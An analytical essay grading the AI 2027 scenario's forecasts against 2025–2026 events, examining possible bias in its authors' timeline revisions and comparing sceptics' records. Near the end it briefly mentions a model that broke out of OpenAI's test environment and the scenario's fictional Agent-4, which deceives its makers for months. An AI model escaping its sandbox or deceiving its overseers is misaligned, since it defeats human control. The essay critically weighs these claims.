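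Even a run of errors in one direction doesn't prove that authors' preferences shaped a scenario. Suppose a scenario contains 20 numerical predictions and 15 turn out too fast. If the predictions were unconnected, and each was as likely to be too slow as too fast, 15 or more would be too fast only about 2 percent of the time. But test scores, revenue and spending on computers all depend on how quickly AI improves, so one honest mistake about that pace could cause all 15 errors. It helps to compare the scenario with forecasts of the same things by people who had less to gain. If those forecasts missed in the same direction, the authors' preferences probably aren't the cause.

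### The team's first grades

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of events with each of the scenario's numerical predictions. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. The paper puts the overall pace in February 2026 at about 0.65.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
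| Leading AI company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real faults in published software. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise by 13 points in a few months, but it rose by 2.5. People who answered a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on the test, expecting a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025 when the real figure was 81. They predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn, and *AI 2027* underestimated revenue too. The survey respondents therefore erred in the same directions as *AI 2027*, although they had no scenario to defend.

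In Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make bolder predictions about test scores. The two beliefs would be linked whether they came from wishes or evidence.

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got it by grouping the predictions by category before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they thought these less reliable and led with the lower figure. For one measure, the length of coding task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the pace was 104 percent against a central run of their 2025 model and 66 percent against their originally published curve, which contained an error.

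*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in autumn 2025, judged that reality was about a month behind the story. This was more favorable than the team's later self-grading, which therefore doesn't look especially lenient.

By August 2026 the team's estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. The team had also stopped counting some expired predictions. These included the predictions of mid-2025 test scores, which had done badly, and the predictions of late-2025 computing figures, which had mostly done well. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but judging the whole record requires including them.

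The same August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assesses the plot's accuracy. The team thought the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate, but the chapter on mid-2026 was less so. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government consolidates its AI projects and prioritizes computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. OpenBrain can also keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff, whereas the team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't yet protect themselves even from current AI agents. The team's largest numerical error was about public concern, because the results of the survey it had chosen to follow hadn't changed.

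### Behind the story and ahead of it

On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic that used a score combining many tests, most of them with checkable answers. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this score before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself now caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. That is roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's help would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

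Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that *AI 2027* doesn't reach this level of help until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, built on Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

The story can be too fast on one measure and too slow on the other because the first measures total progress since publication and the second measures the current speed. Nineteen months after April 2025, events had moved at 75 percent of the story's pace, so they had reached the point it describes for June 2026, about 14 months in. But AI was already speeding up research as much as it does in the story's April 2027.

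The evidence had changed too. In August the speed-up from AI was among the measures furthest behind, partly because the team had cut its estimate of how much AI helped researchers in early 2025. The team based its August figure on surveys and its own judgement of how much faster people worked, and its November figure on the slope of one company's test scores. Some of the jump from behind to ahead therefore reflects a different, and perhaps better, view of the same events.

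The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's total ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The table shows how much of each total AI would account for.

| Total speed-up | If AI causes 80% of the extra | If AI causes 50% of the extra |
| --- | --- | --- |
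| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Readers can't easily choose a row for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How the forecasts moved

The team's forecasts concern several different milestones, and news reports often run them together.

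| Milestone | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the team means by AGI |

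In the story, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and AI is far beyond human experts by the end of the year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026), Lifland's account of the history, criticizes newspapers for comparing 2027, which the team had thought the most likely year for AGI, with the team's new medians. This mistake exaggerates how much the team's forecasts had changed.

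| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates got later throughout 2025, but in April 2026 they got earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to new METR measurements, which showed coding ability growing faster, and to the abilities of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

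In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the two medians to November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive by October 2070.

After METR's report, all the November authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The team had therefore returned to its original year, 2027, for a milestone harder than an Automated Coder and easier than AGI.

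### Following the evidence, or returning to the story?

The lengthening of timelines in 2025 is good evidence against the simplest charge of bias. Kokotajlo was famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, yet in November 2025 he said publicly that events were moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario described. The change also fit Greenblatt's (2025) finding, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that progress on coding tasks was faster than its historical rate but without the very large jumps he had thought possible.

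In 2021 Lifland adjusted for the possibility that people who worry about AI are biased towards early dates, or that people who expect AGI early are drawn to the subject. His median date for AGI was 2060. A year later he moved it to 2050, after finding that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests. Correcting for other people's supposed bias may have made him less accurate. But he also says that his median moved to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Their arguments may have been good, but he can't remember exactly what persuaded him.

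In November, people outside the team also moved towards shorter timelines. Tom Davidson, who had criticised the safeguards in *AI 2040*, reported a strong update in that direction in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Their judgments aren't independent, because both were responding to the same METR report. Cotra also works at METR, though not on this study, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

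The other reading is that the authors have a year in mind and interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it. The November post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the team published it in a hurry, warning that the modelling might contain errors. The shorter forecast strengthens the team's existing call for a pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo wrote that the forecast made him feel fear, sadness and anger. That is consistent with not wanting the outcome, but he might still find it easier to believe evidence that he had been right.

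The team has described how its own expectations could leak into the numbers. Its August forecast used a simple formula. Let *u* be the factor by which AI currently speeds up coding, and let *d* be the number of months in which the gain, *u* − 1, doubles. The team assumed that an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of 20, which gives a waiting time of

*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months

Kokotajlo chose *u* = 2 and *d* = 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. With *d* = 3.5, which he also considered, the date would be November 2027. With *u* = 1.3 and *d* = 5, it would be early 2029. Nobody has measured either number well, so someone who expects 2027 can get that date with reasonable values.

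Three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the same expectations could have influenced every guess. The team acknowledges that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Its members tried not to look at results while setting their inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple formula's answer before he chose some of his inputs.

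The November calculation raises a similar problem. The team kept using its model even though the model had made METR's result look unlikely. It discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's report, and the remaining ones predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in about February 2027. This assumes the model is reliable about what comes after 2026 even though it was wrong about 2026. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Most of the team's simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, so "likely in 2027" doesn't depend only on the faulty model, but without that model the odds are much closer to even.

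In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he had written an explainer largely supporting METR's findings before changing his mind. He thinks Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, since this would be more worthwhile if AI made them more productive, and part of the speed-up would then come from the extra computing power. He also doubts informal staff polls that reported speed-ups of up to 12-fold. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98 percent of them to giving up its best models. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this implies researchers became about 1.3 times as fast, but the estimate leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

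His subtler charge is that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". By that standard, forecasters who changed their dates within days of METR's report should have reacted as quickly to OpenAI's figures, which came out later that month. The team's next revision can fairly be tested the same way.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares *AI 2027* with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks models complete with 80 percent success are more than 110 times longer in the scenario than in practice at the two companies, where they last minutes. Real requests are vaguer than test questions, and some may be impossible, so part of the gap is weak evidence about the models' ability. Naam also has almost no data from Anthropic, the company on which the November forecast is based. Until Anthropic publishes comparable figures, both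 he and the team could be right about the companies they studied.

The revisions of 2025 and early 2026 appear to be responses to evidence. The November revision is harder to judge, because most of the evidence is secret and the conclusion is the one the team had already made famous. In its favor, events will soon show whether it is right.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. It described AI progress year by year from 2022 to 2026, a period that has now nearly passed. The *AI 2027* website credits it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason step by step in writing, that they would use more computing power to answer each question, that the US would control exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million.

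Kokotajlo's story "What 2026 Looks Like" was most clearly wrong about persuasion. He imagined AI propaganda and censorship becoming so effective that the internet would divide into rival ideological territories, and has since conceded that he overestimated the effect. He underestimated progress in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. In the story, AI plays as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also says that AI has added more to economic growth than he predicted.

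These errors go in both directions. He exaggerated one danger, but AI as a whole advanced faster than he wrote, and his median year for AGI at the time was 2029. One success is limited evidence, though, since many people published predictions in 2021 and readers remember this one because it did well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that the team did not expect to be as lucky a second time.

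*What 2026 Looks Like* extended existing trends and described how society would respond. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years, then describes AI rapidly improving itself, which has no earlier trend to extend. Kokotajlo has called the later story more speculative for this reason.

### Grading the sceptics

Gary Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* in 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and some of what he wrote has dates attached.

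| Claim | By late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Marcus: only a small chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025 | Mostly right. The team itself found that AI's help with research was behind the story at that point |
| Marcus: systems like Agent-1 will probably stay at the demonstration stage for years | Wrong. Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 |
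| Marcus: the scenario is too early by years, if not decades | Open. The team's medians were later too, and its November forecast puts the gap at months |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI's effects on society will take decades | Open, and likely to stay so into the 2030s |

Marcus also argued that if great research agents did not arrive by the end of 2025, everything later in the scenario would be delayed. They did not arrive by then, and later developments fell behind the scenario's schedule for a while. But AI's help with research then seems to have moved ahead of that schedule, so a delay at one step did not determine the timing of the next.

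Marcus deserves only modest credit for his correct prediction. If the chance of a breakthrough is 20 percent in any year, someone who always says "not this year" will be right four years in five without knowing anything. Marcus also gave no number for his "small chance", whereas *AI 2027* gave figures that events can show to be wrong. His mistaken prediction about agents erred towards the view he is known for, but neither one wrong prediction nor one correct one is enough to show a pattern.

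*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is harder to check against events because it deliberately covers decades. It also makes narrower claims, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting claim has no date. Kokotajlo's error about persuasion slightly supports the persuasion claim.

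METR's tests in November also gave the essay some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. Rapid coding progress, even if it continued for another two years, would be compatible with the essay's prediction that AI will spread slowly through society. A sharp rise in unemployment across many occupations by 2028 would count against that prediction.

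*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was more cautious. It predicted that events would clearly falsify Anthropic's forecast by mid-2027. It also predicted that by early 2027 AI might speed up research engineering inside the leading AI companies about twofold, and would usually manage tasks that take one of their engineers a full day. AI had passed the full-day mark on METR's tests by November 2026, but the figures that Naam collected suggest it hasn't come close on real company work. Of the other cautious accounts, CFG's Plateau has matched events poorly, and some of the support for the 0.4 percent estimate for 2043 is gone.

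### What an accurate pace leaves untested

Almost all the frightening events in *AI 2027* are still in the future. In the scenario, the American government starts bringing AI companies under its influence in early 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The two endings take place after that.

When a scenario correctly predicts the pace of AI progress, its ending becomes more likely only to the extent that the ending depends on pace. A reader might give rapid progress a 30 percent chance and think that, if it comes, humans have a 50 percent chance of losing control. That gives the whole scenario a 15 percent chance. If the news from 2026 raises her estimate for rapid progress to 60 percent, the scenario's chance rises to 30 percent, but she has learned nothing about whether rapid progress would lead to loss of control. A second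 reader who started with the same estimate for rapid progress but put the risk of losing control at 5 percent would go from 1.5 percent to 3. The news would give him no reason to think the first reader's estimate of that risk was better than his.

Among the story's predictions whose dates have passed, the political ones have been less accurate than the technical ones. China hasn't reorganised its AI industry as the story describes, and real AI companies have weaker security than the fictional OpenBrain. These details matter to the endings, because fear of China pushes the story's committee towards carrying on, and the theft of the best model keeps China close.

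The claims about misaligned AI have had no real test. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely answer on timing, misalignment and government involvement, then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. The team put the chance of the particular goals that its AI develops at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The model that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July shows that a model can ignore limits while pursuing a task, but Agent-4 deceives its makers for months to serve its own aims. Faster progress on tests is no evidence that real systems will do the same.

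Since August the team has made its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. That is sensible for people who are asking governments to intervene, but it gives them an excuse if the predicted events don't happen by the forecast dates, unless they say beforehand how large a slowdown would mean the condition wasn't met. If companies or governments stop in time, as the team hopes, nobody will find out whether the race ending was right.
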